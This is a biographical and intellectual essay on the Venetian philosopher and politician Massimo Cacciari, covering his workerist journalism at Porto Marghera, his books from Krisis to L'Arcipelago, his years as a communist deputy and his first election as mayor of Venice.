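# Massimo Cacciari: Philosopher, Communist Deputy and Mayor of Venice

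## Studies at Padua and the workers' journals, 1944–1970

Massimo Cacciari, born in Venice on 5 June 1944, is an Italian philosopher and politician. He was a communist deputy in the Italian parliament from 1976 to 1983 and mayor of Venice from 1993 to 2000 and again from 2005 to 2010. He also took a seat in the European Parliament in 1999. Fondazione Bracco's *Massimo Cacciari* records that he gave it up the next year when he was elected to the regional council of the Veneto. He became full professor of aesthetics at IUAV, Venice's university institute of architecture, in 1985. In 2002 he founded the philosophy faculty of the Vita-Salute San Raffaele University in Milan, which he headed until 2005.

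### The PCI, the workerists and Porto Marghera

Cacciari later entered parliament for the Italian Communist Party (PCI), the largest communist party in Western Europe until it dissolved itself in 1991. The Christian Democrats kept it out of national government from 1947 on, but it ran cities and had close ties to the biggest trade union federation. After the war, Palmiro Togliatti, who led the party until his death in 1964, committed it to parliamentary politics. Some former partisans and many younger militants thought he had given up a chance for revolution.

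Workerism (*operaismo*) grew out of that impatience, though it began closer to the Socialists than to the PCI. Raniero Panzieri had edited the Socialist Party's theoretical journal, lost favour with its leaders and gone to work for the publisher Einaudi in Turin. He started *Quaderni rossi* ("Red Notebooks") there in 1961. His ally in Rome was Mario Tronti, a PCI member since the 1950s, whose book *Operai e capitale* ("Workers and Capital", 1966) became the theoretical statement of the whole movement.

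Tronti reversed the usual Marxist account, in which capital develops by its own laws and the workers react. In his account, workers push for higher wages or resist the pace of work, and employers respond with new machines and job grades. The reorganised factory brings together a different workforce, which finds its own ways of resisting. Capitalist development is therefore largely a response to the workers, and their strongest weapon is to refuse their part in production, as Daniel Spaulding explains in the introduction to his translation of Sbardella's *The NEP of Classe Operaia*, a 1980 critique of workerism by a former member of the group. Anyone who believed this had a practical reason to go to the factories and ask questions. The workerists called the method co-research because the workers were to investigate too.

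Young radicals from Venice and Padua went to Porto Marghera, the industrial port on the mainland side of the Venetian lagoon. Its old zone had a shipyard and a works that made coke and glass, and petrochemical companies were building plants in a new zone. Antonio Negri, a political philosopher at Padua eleven years older than Cacciari, recalls in *Toni Negri*, a memoir of the years 1960 to 1969, that he spent evenings reading Marx in Padua or Venice and days among the workers at Marghera. He describes the Veneto as a region with no socialist tradition and almost no unions, where fifteen to twenty thousand people worked in the Marghera chemical plants by the mid-1960s.

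In 1963 more than five thousand workers ignored the factory siren and stayed outside in protest against a cut in holidays. A Workers' Committee grew out of that year's disputes and took no orders from the parties or the unions. It wanted the same pay rise of 5,000 lire for everybody, whereas employers and unions were used to bargaining grade by grade. It also wanted shorter hours and objected to the custom of paying men extra for working in poisonous air. Workers brought moles and canaries killed by the gas to the committee's meetings. On 25 August 1967 they held a general strike without the unions. Negri was one of the agitators and remembers the union officials chiefly as traitors, so his account of them is not fully reliable.

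### Formaggio's seminar

Cacciari studied philosophy at Padua during these years and took his degree in 1967. His teacher, Dino Formaggio, came from Antonio Banfi's Milan school and brought Edmund Husserl's phenomenology, the study of how objects appear in experience. In *Un ricordo di Dino Formaggio*, Cacciari (2020) describes a faculty that was excellent on Greek philosophy and German idealism but slow to take up anything newer. Students went to the art historian Sergio Bettini for newer work, and he gave Cacciari Jacques Derrida's *De la grammatologie* to read as soon as it came out.

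Formaggio regarded aesthetics as a general theory of the sensible, not as the philosophy of art. He took the word back to its Greek root, *aisthesis* (sensation), and treated art as one part of the field. The two inquiries overlap, but a theory of art has to go beyond the psychology and cognition involved in sensation to consider the made object, its technique and its place in history.

Formaggio's stress on technique put him at odds with Benedetto Croce, who had dominated Italian philosophy for decades and held that a work of art was complete in the artist's mind before it was physically made. Formaggio appealed to the older sense of the Latin *ars* and the Greek *techne*, which cover both art and technical skill, and argued that artistic work and industrial production share a root. One of his first Padua students, Giangiorgio Pasqualotto, took up this theme in a thesis on Max Bense, a German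 philosopher of technology, which Cacciari, by then Formaggio's assistant, helped to supervise. In 1970 Pasqualotto published an article on ideology and technology in *Contropiano*, the journal of the workers' movement that Cacciari had helped to found.

Cacciari values Formaggio most for his reading of Hegel on the "death of art". Hegel taught in the 1820s that art had once been the highest form in which a people grasped the truth, but that this task had passed to religion and philosophy. Formaggio used this idea to explain modern art. In Formaggio's view, modern artists continue to work, but their works display their own passing. Each form comes into being with its disappearance already in view, and the artist's thinking about art matters more than the finished object. Cacciari says that he shares the idea entirely, and he has kept to it. Interviewed for Giornale di Brescia's *L'inquietudine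 perenne del colore simbolo e cuore di ogni cosa* (2025), he preferred to speak of art "passing over" into an ironic, experimental kind, with Marcel Duchamp as its emblem, and argued that there would be no truth without its "negative". The reading fits Duchamp and the happenings of the 1960s better than it fits the many painters who still wanted to produce finished pictures.

Cacciari encountered two German authors through the seminar. One was Nicolai Hartmann, a realist, whose work provided the seminar's hardest puzzle. A painting is a definite object, yet no list of its properties captures what makes it a work of art. Neither a realist who takes the object as simply given nor an idealist who takes it as the expression of a creating subject can explain this. Cacciari concludes that subject and object exist only in relation to each other. He edited an anthology of Hartmann's writings soon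 after he became Formaggio's assistant. The other author was Georg Simmel, the Berlin philosopher and sociologist, who belonged to no school and whom Formaggio loved. Cacciari later translated Simmel's posthumous diary and dedicated the translation to Formaggio's memory.

It is hard to tell how much of this is Formaggio and how much is Cacciari looking back after fifty years. In the memoir, Cacciari links the seminar to Nietzsche and Walter Benjamin, and says its real theme was the crisis of philosophy and of Western values, which became his own theme. He also concedes that Formaggio had read little Benjamin and did not count Nietzsche among his authors.

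Cacciari probably wrote his degree thesis on Kant's *Critique of Judgment*, a work on beauty and purpose in nature. Università di Bologna's *Proposta di conferimento della Laurea Magistrale ad honorem*, drawn up around 2014 to propose him for an honorary degree, names the book, the year and Formaggio as supervisor. Fondazione Prada's *Massimo Cacciari* agrees and adds Bettini as a second professor. Bignotti (2024), a *Corriere della Sera* announcement of a lecture by Cacciari, also gives Kant as the subject. Le Conversazioni's *Massimo Cacciari*, a short biography for a literary festival, instead gives György Lukács, the Hungarian Marxist. The notices that give Kant may well copy one another, but the Bologna document is a formal academic record with details that the Lukács version lacks. The confusion probably arose because Cacciari was responsible for Italian editions of Lukács, which Círculo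 de Bellas Artes' *Massimo Cacciari* mentions.

### From *Angelus Novus* to *Contropiano*

In 1964, the year he turned twenty and well before he graduated, Cacciari founded *Angelus Novus*, a journal of aesthetics named after the 1920 Paul Klee picture that Benjamin had owned and described as the angel of history. He directed it with Cesare De Michelis, who was a year older and later ran the publishing house Marsilio, according to SoloLibri's *Morto l'editore Cesare De Michelis*. The journal lasted until at least 1971, when number 21 opened with a long essay by Cacciari on the big city and "the dialectic of the negative". The Dutch essay *De architectuur als fabel of Cacciari in Amerika* identifies this piece as a study of Simmel and the first version of his book *Metropolis*.

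Tronti started *Classe operaia* ("Working Class") in 1964 after breaking with Panzieri. Spaulding counts Cacciari among its contributors, along with Negri, the literary critic Alberto Asor Rosa and the sociologist Romano Alquati. The introduction to Tronti's *Nuestro operaismo* places Cacciari earlier, among the people Panzieri gathered around *Quaderni rossi* in 1961. Cacciari was about seventeen then, so the introduction probably combines events from several years.

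The new journal came out at a bad time for its theory. The strike wave of 1962 had ebbed, credit was tight, employers were threatening layoffs, and workers were drifting back to the PCI. Sbardella counts eight issues in 1964, four in 1965, two in 1966 and a last one in March 1967, after the group had already decided to dissolve. He blames Tronti's assumption that whatever the working class did was an advance. On that assumption, Tronti had to find a strategy even in the workers' return to the party, and he reconciled with the PCI himself in 1967. Sbardella was arguing against former comrades, and one could answer that Tronti had simply noticed that the workers were going back. On either reading, workerists had to choose between trying to win the PCI from inside and building something outside it.

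*Contropiano* ("Counterplan") split almost at once over whether to work through the PCI. Asor Rosa, Cacciari and Negri founded it in 1968, and from the second issue Negri was no longer among its directors. He wanted workers' organisations independent of the party and the unions, like the committee at Porto Marghera. Asor Rosa and Tronti, who wrote for the journal from the start, wanted to work through the PCI, and Cacciari stayed with Asor Rosa. According to Negri, the Marghera committee suspended relations with the *Classe operaia* intellectuals once they opted for "entryism", meaning entry into the PCI in order to change it. The second issue still printed an essay by Negri on Marx and economic crises, directly before one by Tronti entitled "The party as a problem".

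Cacciari and Negri broke over politics but went on reading each other. In 1970 *Contropiano* carried a long note by Cacciari, "Vita Cartesii est simplicissima". *Antonio Negri e i classici* (Assennato, Centanni and Masiero, 2025) reprints it as one of his two contributions on Negri as a philosopher. The other is the obituary he wrote in December 2023. Between the two, Negri became a severe critic of Cacciari's work of the 1970s.

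The same volume lists the contents of all twelve issues of *Contropiano*, which closed at the end of 1971. Cacciari wrote for every issue, contributing twenty pieces in four years, five of them with co-authors. Asor Rosa contributed nine. The largest group of Cacciari's pieces deals with economics and the labour movement, with titles on contract bargaining, job grading, European integration and theories of development. Three pieces cover the French revolt of May 1968 and its aftermath, and two cover imperialism. Only four are plainly philosophical, but one, "On the genesis of negative thought" (1969), takes up some seventy pages. It appeared in the same issue as an article on wage equality and the behaviour of workers. Negative thought is Cacciari's name for the line from Schopenhauer through Nietzsche to Wittgenstein that denies that contradictions can be finally reconciled.

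His longest piece of factory research is "Capitalist development and the cycle of struggles", on the Porto Marghera plants of Montecatini-Edison, a chemical giant formed by merger in 1966. It runs to about a hundred pages and was published in two parts, in the third issue of 1968 and the second of 1969. It applies the workerist thesis in its title to a single firm, treating the company's investment and its labour disputes as one history in which each round of conflict changes the conditions for the next. Marghera was a good place to test this because the petrochemical plants and their workforce were new, and the demand for an equal pay rise challenged the grading system that management used to keep workers divided. The subject was also topical, since by autumn 1968 militants were handing out leaflets about that summer's Marghera disputes to workers at Fiat and Pirelli.

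Cacciari returned to the subject in 1970 with a history of ten years of struggles at the Châtillon plant in Porto Marghera, written with Antonio Manotti. Negri names a Manotti among the leading workers at Châtillon. This is very probably the same man, and if so, the article is co-research in the strict sense, written by a philosopher and a worker from the plant. Cacciari published an essay on job grades and class composition in the next issue and, in 1971, a study of the chemical industry as a whole, written with Stefania Potenza.

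All this has led some biographers to link him to Potere Operaio ("Workers' Power"). In the mid-1960s this was the name of a group of agitators in the Veneto, allied with *Classe operaia* and active at the Marghera gates; from 1969 it was the name of a national revolutionary organisation with Negri among its leaders. A literary agency's profile, *Massimo Cacciari*, mentions a "brief affiliation" before he joined the PCI but gives no dates. The earlier group is much more likely, because he was writing for *Classe operaia* in those years and by the middle of 1968 had already sided against Negri on the question of the party. Even in that group he seems to have been more a sympathiser than an organiser. Negri's memoir names many of the people who built the Workers' Committee but not Cacciari, though it does mention that Venetian intellectuals and students from IUAV attended the September 1967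 meeting at which the committee declared its independence.

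## The architecture school, Krisis and Parliament, 1970–1984

Cacciari spent the 1970s teaching philosophy to architects. The historian Manfredo Tafuri came from Rome in 1968 to direct the history of architecture section at IUAV, and Cacciari joined his staff within a couple of years, according to Day's *Strategies in the metropolitan Merz*. Tafuri was close to the leading workerists, so the post kept Cacciari among people who shared his politics. Cacciari became an associate professor at IUAV in 1982, three years before his full professorship.

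Tafuri thought the architectural profession depended on the illusion that a single well-designed project could change society and withstand the economic forces around it. In his view, even the Karl-Marx-Hof, a Viennese housing estate with services for 5,000 residents, repeated this error on a larger scale. For this argument he needed an account of the city as an economic process, and Cacciari did most to provide one.

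### The metropolis

Cacciari's essay "The Dialectics of the Negative and the Metropolis" came out in 1973, two years after an early version in *Angelus Novus*. It starts from Simmel's "The Metropolis and Mental Life" (1903). Simmel argued that people in a big city face more impressions than their nerves can handle. They protect themselves by responding with the intellect rather than with feeling, and in time they lose the energy to react to anything new. Simmel called such a person blasé. He also blamed money for this attitude, because it turns every difference between things into a difference in price.

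Cacciari used Marx to take the point about money much further. Marx distinguished a commodity's use value (what it is good for) from its exchange value (what it will fetch). Money is the universal equivalent because it exchanges for everything. Cacciari argues that in the metropolis everyone and everything comes to resemble money in this respect, and qualities count only so far as someone can quantify them. The blasé man knows this. Cacciari writes that he can buy goods and people, but "he cannot name them, he cannot love them". Simmel had described the blasé attitude as a defence of the nerves, but Cacciari treats it as a fairly accurate grasp of how capitalism works.

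On this reading, "metropolis" means capitalist life as a whole, once rationalization has spread from the factory into people's private lives, rather than a kind of place. Rationalization is the continual ordering of a reality full of conflict by calculation, science and administration, and Cacciari thinks it never ends. Day points out that the concept fits the Venice of the 1960s, with its palaces on one side of the lagoon and Porto Marghera on the other, just as well as it fits the usual examples, Berlin and New York.

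Cacciari and Tafuri accepted Lukács's account of how relations between people under capitalism come to look like relations between things, but they disagreed with him about art. Lukács defended the organic, well-rounded work against montage. They thought this far too defensive, because the organic city that went with such art survived only as an object of nostalgia. Tafuri wanted artists to move on from Edvard Munch's *Scream*, which expresses horror at the loss of values, to El Lissitzky's *Story of Two Squares*, a Soviet picture book made of plain geometrical shapes. Lissitzky had found a language for people who already lived without those values.

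Day compares the concept of the metropolis with the "spectacle" of the French writer Guy Debord and finds both so broad that they can become vague. Cacciari's Marghera articles had dealt with the investments and disputes of particular plants, and readers could check them against the record, but it is much harder to say what would count against a theory of the metropolis.

### *Krisis*, step by step

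*Krisis* (1976), subtitled an essay on the crisis of negative thought from Nietzsche to Wittgenstein, made Cacciari famous in Italy. In it he argues against Hegel's dialectic, in which each contradiction is taken up and resolved in a higher unity. Cacciari denies that any final resolution is possible, in science or in society, but he also denies that this is a reason for despair. Each crisis forces people to build a new order, which will have its own crisis. Catapano, in *Coincidentia Oppositorum*, sets out the argument as a sequence that begins with Kant.

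Kant wanted to defend Newton's concepts of space and time against George Berkeley's criticisms. He argued that space and time are forms the human mind brings to all experience, and he linked them to the basic concepts of the understanding through rules he called schemata, which determine how a concept applies to what we sense. On this account, nature is regular because the mind that knows it has a fixed structure, and concepts are bound to fit the world as we experience it.

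Schopenhauer removed this guarantee. He reduced the world of experience to mere representation and identified true reality with Kant's noumenon, the thing as it is apart from our knowledge. Kant had used that idea only to mark the limit of what we can know. If the noumenon is the substance of things, reality lies outside the forms of our knowledge, and nothing ensures that our concepts correspond to it. Schopenhauer concluded, pessimistically, that we should renounce the will to live. Cacciari thinks this does not follow. Reason's forms plainly do something even if they do not mirror reality, and Schopenhauer left open the problem of what they do.

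The Austrian physicist and philosopher Ernst Mach answered that scientific concepts are models that organise sensations as economically as possible and help us to predict events. They fit reality only to the extent that they work, and nothing guarantees in advance that they will. Mach accepted the results of Newton's physics but wanted to remove its metaphysics and match concepts perfectly to sense data. Cacciari compares him with Eugen von Böhm-Bawerk and the other neoclassical economists of the same period, who rejected Marx's labour theory of value and tried to explain markets by a perfect balance of supply and demand.

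In Cacciari's view, both projects failed because they treated crisis as something outside the system. Neither theory could account for an event like relativity overturning Newtonian mechanics, or monopolies and tariffs overturning the free market. The comparison is clever but hard on Mach, whose attack on Newton's absolute space helped lead Einstein to relativity.

Cacciari uses Nietzsche to argue against Mach, relying mainly on notes from 1885 to 1889 that Nietzsche never published. Mach had assumed that the observer is separate from the object, that the object is stable, that we can perceive it purely, and that true sentences reduce to such perceptions. Nietzsche rejects these assumptions because he sees the world as a becoming full of contradictions, in which whoever observes also intervenes. Logic is therefore a means of taking possession of the world, not a discovery of an order that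 was already there, and truth is a way of arranging what the senses provide so that we can use it.

Nietzsche and Mach both judge concepts by their usefulness, but for Mach a concept is useful if it agrees with a finite set of data, while for Nietzsche it is useful if it pushes rationalization further, a task that is never complete. Cacciari therefore reads the will to power as a theory of science, against the common view of it as a cult of instinct. He goes too far when he also finds in it an anticipation of the Copenhagen interpretation of quantum mechanics. Heisenberg's uncertainty principle limits how definite a particle's position and momentum can be at the same time, but it does not make nature contradictory, and physicists have never agreed on the Copenhagen reading of it.

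Wittgenstein nearly completes the sequence. In the *Tractatus* he treated every meaningful sentence as a compound of elementary ones that picture facts. He later replaced this view with "language games", practices with their own rules, in which a word's meaning is its use. Cacciari is most interested in what this implies for mathematics, particularly why everyone who adds two and two must get four. We count as we do because it gives good results, and once we stop looking for a deeper truth behind the rules, their only authority is their internal coherence. Cacciari thinks they are inexorable precisely because they have no other authority.

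Cacciari's one complaint is that Wittgenstein still believed philosophy should bring us back to a normal, everyday use of language. For Cacciari, anyone who puts a language in order has already changed it, so Wittgenstein should have gone on to ask how language games change. Cacciari does credit him with understanding that philosophy cannot change them. He therefore ends his book on the foundations of knowledge by leaving the problem to politics, citing Marx's thesis that philosophers have only interpreted the world and that the point is to change it.

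In the last two chapters of *Krisis*, Cacciari looks for negative thought in the music of Mahler and Schönberg, the novels of Robert Musil, the paintings of Klimt and the psychology of Freud. The book did much to introduce Italians to Wittgenstein in his Austrian context. Historians of philosophy have since placed Cacciari among the Italian postmodernists, with Aldo Gargani and Gianni Vattimo, but Catapano did not find the label in any of the books he examined. It fits Cacciari only loosely. He thinks classical reason broke down around 1900, but he takes a harder kind of discipline from the breakdown.

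### Politics without a master science

In *Pensiero negativo e razionalizzazione* ("Negative thought and rationalization", 1977), Cacciari draws the political conclusion, now identifying dialectical thought with bourgeois political culture and economics. Schopenhauer's renunciation reminds him of the neoclassical theory of saving, in which people give up immediate satisfaction so that capital can accumulate. Nietzsche turned renunciation into its opposite, acceptance of life and its conflicts. He also had a reason unrelated to logic for rejecting the dialectic. Power exists only where there is conflict, so reconciling all conflicts would leave nothing to exercise power over.

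Edmund Husserl had made a last attempt to ground the sciences in philosophy again, starting from the experience of the knowing subject. Cacciari sides with Martin Heidegger, who held that modern technology fulfils the Western philosophical tradition rather than departing from it. If so, nobody can step outside technology to judge or direct it, and Marxists too have to work inside it. For Cacciari, politics becomes a technique for understanding and governing economic and social contradictions. The people and groups it governs remain foreign to its logic, and it never absorbs them.

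For example, a chemist, a banker and a union negotiator at Porto Marghera, in Cacciari's own region, each reason by rules that the others' rules cannot replace. A minister has no higher science into which he can translate their reasoning, but he can keep all three dealing with one another. This is roughly the job Cacciari gives to politics. Politics is one language game among many, but its content is the other games.

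Tronti published his own version in the same year, in a book on the "autonomy of the political". He argued that political power as a whole has its own logic, independent of its supposed foundation in society. Marxists had usually treated the state as an expression of economic interests. Tronti also thought that the Italian state was inefficient and lagged behind the economy, which gave the workers' party an opportunity to take over the administration and modernise it. This was a remarkable change for two former workerists, who in the 1960s had expected the initiative to come from the factory floor.

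Cacciari had said much the same to party readers on 2 July 1976, in an article for *Rinascita*, the PCI's cultural journal. *Beyond nihilism* (Mandarini, 2009) quotes a passage in which Cacciari questions whether Marxism should give science a philosophical foundation. He would rather see Marxists abandon "the rafts and ladders" and enter the politics of technology and research "without emergency exits". His term in the Chamber of Deputies began three days later.

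### Negri's objection

Negri reviewed *Krisis* in the journal *aut aut* in 1976 and reprinted the review in a book of 1982. He agreed with Cacciari that Hegel's dialectic makes every conflict serve the system, so that a strike, for example, becomes another stage in the growth of capital. But he complained that Cacciari had kept conflict from being absorbed in this way only by emptying it of content. The conflicts in *Krisis* are between languages and sets of rules, and the workers have disappeared.

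Workerists had always had to ask how a class that acts autonomously should organise itself. According to Negri, Cacciari makes this question disappear instead of answering it, since he treats language games, rather than the class, as autonomous and judges organisation by how well the games work. The argument is then circular, because an organisation proves itself by its success in dealing with reality, but only the organisation can decide what counts as reality and hence as success. Negri called this a "complete sophism". *Krisis* seems to bear him out when it states that to have power is to be integrated into the system. A party that believed this would aim to run the existing state well but would lose any reason of its own for doing so.

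Mandarini restates the case with two additions. One concerns the "mystical" in Wittgenstein, which Cacciari explains as the experience of a limit. In Cacciari's account, there is nothing beyond our languages, and so we are free to formulate and manipulate the world within them. Mandarini replies that this nothing serves as a foundation, since all the language games depend on it, and that Cacciari, who wanted to do without foundations, has ended up with a negative one. Mandarini borrows the point from the philosopher Giorgio Agamben, who had made it against Heidegger and the nihilism of the time.

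Mandarini also discusses the "historic compromise", the understanding with the Christian Democrats that the PCI pursued under its secretary Enrico Berlinguer. In his account, the Christian Democrats kept the party from real power while drawing it into the repression of the far left. Negri was arrested in April 1979 and spent years in prison. Mandarini concludes that entryism turned into *trasformismo*, the old Italian practice by which a governing majority absorbs its opponents. He also sees an early version of Tony Blair's politics in *Krisis*, with its talk of including people in a system that nobody proposes to change.

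Some of this criticism does not apply to Cacciari. A technocrat believes that social problems have correct solutions and that experts can find them, which Cacciari denies. Mandarini concedes in a footnote that Cacciari could fairly object to the phrase "from above", because the language games in *Krisis* have no fixed hierarchy. The failure of the historic compromise does not refute Cacciari's theory either, which never implied that a party was sure to win by taking part in government. Negri's own alternative was a conflict rooted in the being of a class, one that would neither dissolve into formal rules nor end in a Hegelian reconciliation, but Mandarini admits that Negri never worked this out satisfactorily.

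The charge of circularity is harder to answer. If effectiveness is the only test, nothing in *Krisis* or its sequel explains why the workers' party should govern rather than a competent conservative one. Cacciari had an answer as a communist, and his years of research at Marghera show that he cared about it, but he had not derived it from negative thought.

### Deputy for Venice–Treviso

Italian voters then chose a party list and could also cast preference votes for individual candidates on it. Cacciari received 11,308 preference votes in the constituency of Venice and Treviso in 1976. In 1979 he received 14,262, about a quarter more, although the PCI lost ground nationally. He sat in the Chamber from 5 July 1976 to 11 July 1983 and served throughout on its industry committee, which suited him because he had written a study of the chemical industry.

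Cacciari, Luciano Barca, Giovanni Berlinguer and two other communist deputies signed the first bill presented in the parliament elected in June 1979, which dealt with solar power and other renewable energy. Oil prices were rising steeply that summer, and diesel had run out at filling stations along parts of the motorway between Milan and Florence. The party's daily, l'Unità, described the bill next to a commentary on American wastefulness, *Non servono toni apocalittici serve un nuovo modello di consumi* (1979).

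The bill's sponsors started from the premise that no single source, including nuclear power, could solve the energy problem. They also objected that Europe's power stations and boilers burned oil at around 1,000 degrees to provide heat that people needed at far lower temperatures. Low-temperature heat made up 31.7 per cent of Italy's energy demand, and solar panels could supply much of it. The sponsors cited a national research council estimate that solar energy would replace 4.3 per cent of conventional energy over the next ten years with weak incentives, and they thought systematic incentives could raise the figure to 12.8 per cent.

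To get there they proposed tax relief and an end to most of the permits households needed for solar water heating. They also wanted to exempt small renewable plants from the monopoly of Enel, the state electricity company. Cooperatives, blocks of flats and consortia would be allowed to generate up to two megawatts from sun, wind, water or organic waste, provided they used the electricity among themselves. Five-year programmes would develop the technology, and the first was to meet 3 per cent of the country's needs from renewable sources by 1985.

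The oil crisis explains the bill well enough, although its combination of several energy systems and a public programme to coordinate them resembles Cacciari's philosophy. The bill had five signatories, and nobody can tell which parts were his. The figures come from the party's own case for the bill. It is still a useful example of what he meant by politics inside technology, because the deputies argued about temperatures, megawatts and permits, and communists proposed to loosen a state monopoly that hindered a better use of energy.

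### Joining and leaving the PCI

Sources disagree about when Cacciari joined the PCI. An official curriculum vitae lists him on a party executive from 1970, while another account says he joined in 1976. The earlier date is more likely. He had already sided with those who wanted to work through the PCI in 1968, and at some point in the 1970s he was responsible for industrial policy in its Veneto organisation, probably before he went to Rome. The later date probably comes from confusing his entry into the party with his entry into parliament.

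Cacciari was almost certainly a member of the PCI by 1979. The party put many non-members on its lists, and when *l'Unità* printed the lists on 30 April that year, it marked these candidates as independents, including some who already sat in parliament. It listed Cacciari, who was standing for Venice and Treviso, simply as "deputy". Asor Rosa, his old colleague from *Contropiano*, stood in Rome and belonged to a committee of the party's federation there.

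Some accounts say he left the Communist Party in 1983, and others say 1984, after Berlinguer's death in June of that year. His term in the Chamber ended in July 1983, so that year may only be when he stopped being a communist deputy, and 1984 is the better guess.

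## Books on law and Europe, and the first years as mayor, 1984–2000

After he left Parliament, Cacciari wrote mostly about theology and art. He had already begun to move toward these subjects through his work with Luigi Nono, a Venetian avant-garde composer and fellow communist. Nono set texts that Cacciari assembled for *Das atmende Klarsein*, *Io, frammento dal Prometeo* and finally the opera *Prometeo*, which premiered in Venice in September 1984. The opera has no plot or staging. Cacciari built the text around Prometheus, the Titan who stole fire for mankind, using passages from Aeschylus, Hesiod, Hölderlin, Benjamin and others. Nono broke up the words so thoroughly that listeners can seldom follow them. Prometheus breaks the law of Zeus, and law was the subject of Cacciari's next book.

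### Kafka's open door

*Icone della Legge* ("Icons of the Law", 1985) is about what remains once people stop believing in natural rules that give reality a single meaning. Cacciari looks for images of this lost law in Franz Rosenzweig's religious philosophy, Freud's and Schönberg's versions of Moses, L. E. J. Brouwer's mathematics and Klee's writings on art. Their common theme is antinomy, a conflict between two claims that both hold, so nobody can give up either. Catapano finds it most clearly in the chapters on Kafka and on religious icons.

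In Kafka's parable "Before the Law", a man from the country comes to an open door that leads to the Law, but a doorkeeper tells him he may not go in now. He waits beside the door for years, trying to bribe the doorkeeper. As he is dying, he asks why nobody else has ever come, since everyone wants to reach the Law. The doorkeeper answers that this entrance was meant only for the man, and shuts it.

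The doorkeeper has told the man that the door is his and that he may not use it. According to Cacciari, the man takes this contradiction for a riddle with one consistent, hidden answer, so he waits for somebody to reveal it and never takes in the open door in front of him. For Cacciari, the door stands for the absence of any Law that could settle the contradiction, and it conceals nothing.

He reads *The Castle* in the same way. Its hero, K., receives contradictory orders from the officials and cannot act, because he thinks he must find the one correct instruction behind them. Cacciari asks whether the contradictions might mean that K. is free with regard to the orders. He admits that this thought comes "from Kafka, rather than in him", so it is partly his own philosophy. Just before he dies, the countryman sees a radiance streaming from the doorway, which is hard to explain if there is nothing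 beyond it. But the reading does explain why the man's patience ruins him, and it continues the argument of *Krisis* that the lack of a final order is no reason for despair.

The chapter on icons applies the same idea to theology. The Byzantine iconoclasts thought that an image of Christ must either truly show the divine face or be an idol that should be destroyed. Pavel Florensky, a Russian priest and mathematician, defended icons by rejecting this choice. He argued that an icon can make the divine present and still be a painted panel. Cacciari generalises from this, arguing that a truth that excluded its own opposite would leave out part of life, so it would not be the truth about the whole of life and could not save it.

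In *The Necessary Angel* (1986) he returned to Florensky and traced the figure of the angel, a messenger between the visible and the invisible, from its Babylonian origins to modern poets and painters. *Dell'Inizio* ("On the Beginning", 1990) is much longer and harder, and sets out the theoretical case for his whole position. Drawing on the German idealist F. W. J. Schelling, Cacciari argues that a real beginning must also be free to begin nothing, whereas philosophers have often pictured it as a cause from which the world had to follow. He concludes that the beginning holds opposite possibilities together without excluding either, and that antinomy therefore belongs to reality from the start.

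### The archipelago

Cacciari drew the political consequences in *Geo-filosofia dell'Europa* ("Geophilosophy of Europe", 1994) and *L'Arcipelago* ("The Archipelago", 1997), both published while he was mayor of Venice. In them he asks how people with incompatible beliefs can live together. He rejects the usual liberal answer, tolerance, because we tolerate beliefs we do not think true. A Catholic who merely tolerates a Protestant has decided which of them is right, and Cacciari does not think a real peace can rest on that judgment.

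He starts instead from difference. A thing can be distinct only from something else, so to remain distinct, it needs the others. Nothing above the parties obliges them to stay together, and if something did, they would no longer be fully distinct. He concludes, paradoxically, that the tie is closest between those who are most able to separate. Friends, for example, have a stronger bond than cellmates, even though friends are free to leave each other.

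His model is *De pace fidei* ("On the Peace of Faith"), which the German cardinal Nicholas of Cusa wrote in 1453. In Cacciari's reading, each religion's dogmas are conjectures about a truth that nobody can reach. A conjecture is true as long as those who hold it know that it is not the Truth itself, and they know this because other conjectures exist. Believers should therefore hold firmly to their own faith and want others to hold just as firmly to theirs. This asks a lot of believers, most of whom do not regard their creed as a conjecture. Cusa hoped for a single religion with a variety of rites, so he wanted more unity than Cacciari's version suggests.

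The archipelago is Cacciari's image of Europe as distinct islands joined by the sea that separates them. The islands share only the search for a homeland that all of them lack. He warns that Europe could harden into a hierarchy governed from one centre, or break up into islands that want nothing to do with one another. To prevent the breakup, each island has to discover that it is itself made of many languages and ways of life. In his later essay *Europe or Philosophy*, Cacciari still calls the will to impose union on Europe's opposites "a sort of original violence".

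*L'Arcipelago* ends with Nietzsche's *Übermensch*. Cacciari describes him as a person so free of the wish to possess anything that he can receive any stranger as a guest, which is almost the reverse of the man of superior strength most readers picture. In *L'oltreuomo di Cacciari? Annega nel molteplice*, a review for l'Unità, the philosopher Franco Rella (1997) asked how such a person could take any risk in meeting a stranger. Somebody who has emptied himself of his identity has nothing to lose, and it is hard to see how he could still differ from his guest. Rella preferred to preserve the borders of the islands, because a border both divides and joins, and people discover who they are in the friction there. This is a fair objection to the book's last pages, but it does not apply to the archipelago itself, because Cacciari's islands are supposed to stay distinct.

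Catapano's deeper objection is to the notion of contradiction. Aristotle held that a thing cannot both have and lack the same property at the same time and in the same respect, and that anyone who denies this relies on it in doing so. Reality contains tensions, rivalries and conflicts, such as two armies fighting over a hill, but in Catapano's view contradictions exist only in what people say. He adds that Cacciari does not need to claim that reality itself is contradictory. Karl Popper treated scientific theories as conjectures and Thomas Kuhn made crisis a normal part of science, and both kept Aristotle's principle. One can also defend a community of distinct peoples without finding a tragic split in being.

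Catapano recognises that Cacciari argues the point in *Dell'Inizio* but openly leaves that book aside, so his objection does not refute the full theory. It still puts the burden of proof on Cacciari, because the examples in the more accessible books work just as well if "contradiction" only means a conflict that nobody can settle. K., for instance, has two orders he cannot obey together, which is an ordinary practical predicament.

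Catapano also asks why anyone should work for the archipelago if conflict can never disappear, and why contradictions need saving if nothing can destroy them. Cacciari has a good answer. Conflict in general may be permanent, but a particular people, language or faith can vanish, and the two dangers he describes for Europe are both ways that happens.

### Venice elects a philosopher

Cacciari ran for mayor in 1993, when a corruption scandal was destroying the parties that had governed Italy since the war. The Los Angeles Times' *Italian Voters Make a Sharp Turn to Left* (1993) reported that more than 3,000 politicians, business leaders and officials were under suspicion. A new law let voters choose their mayor directly, with a runoff if no candidate won a majority. Previously, the parties had bargained over the post after the election. The Democratic Party of the Left (PDS), the main successor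 to the PCI, backed Cacciari.

Cacciari took 42.3 per cent of the vote in the first round, according to Wikipedia's *Municipal elections in Veneto*. Aldo Mariconda, a businessman new to politics, came second with 26.5 per cent for the Northern League, which wanted far more autonomy for the north. The Christian Democrat Giovanni Castellani finished third with 23.4 per cent and missed the runoff. Cacciari won the runoff on 5 December by 55.4 per cent to 44.6. His vote rose from 89,034 in the first round to 107,497 in the second, according to *1993 Italian local elections*, so he must have picked up some centrist voters.

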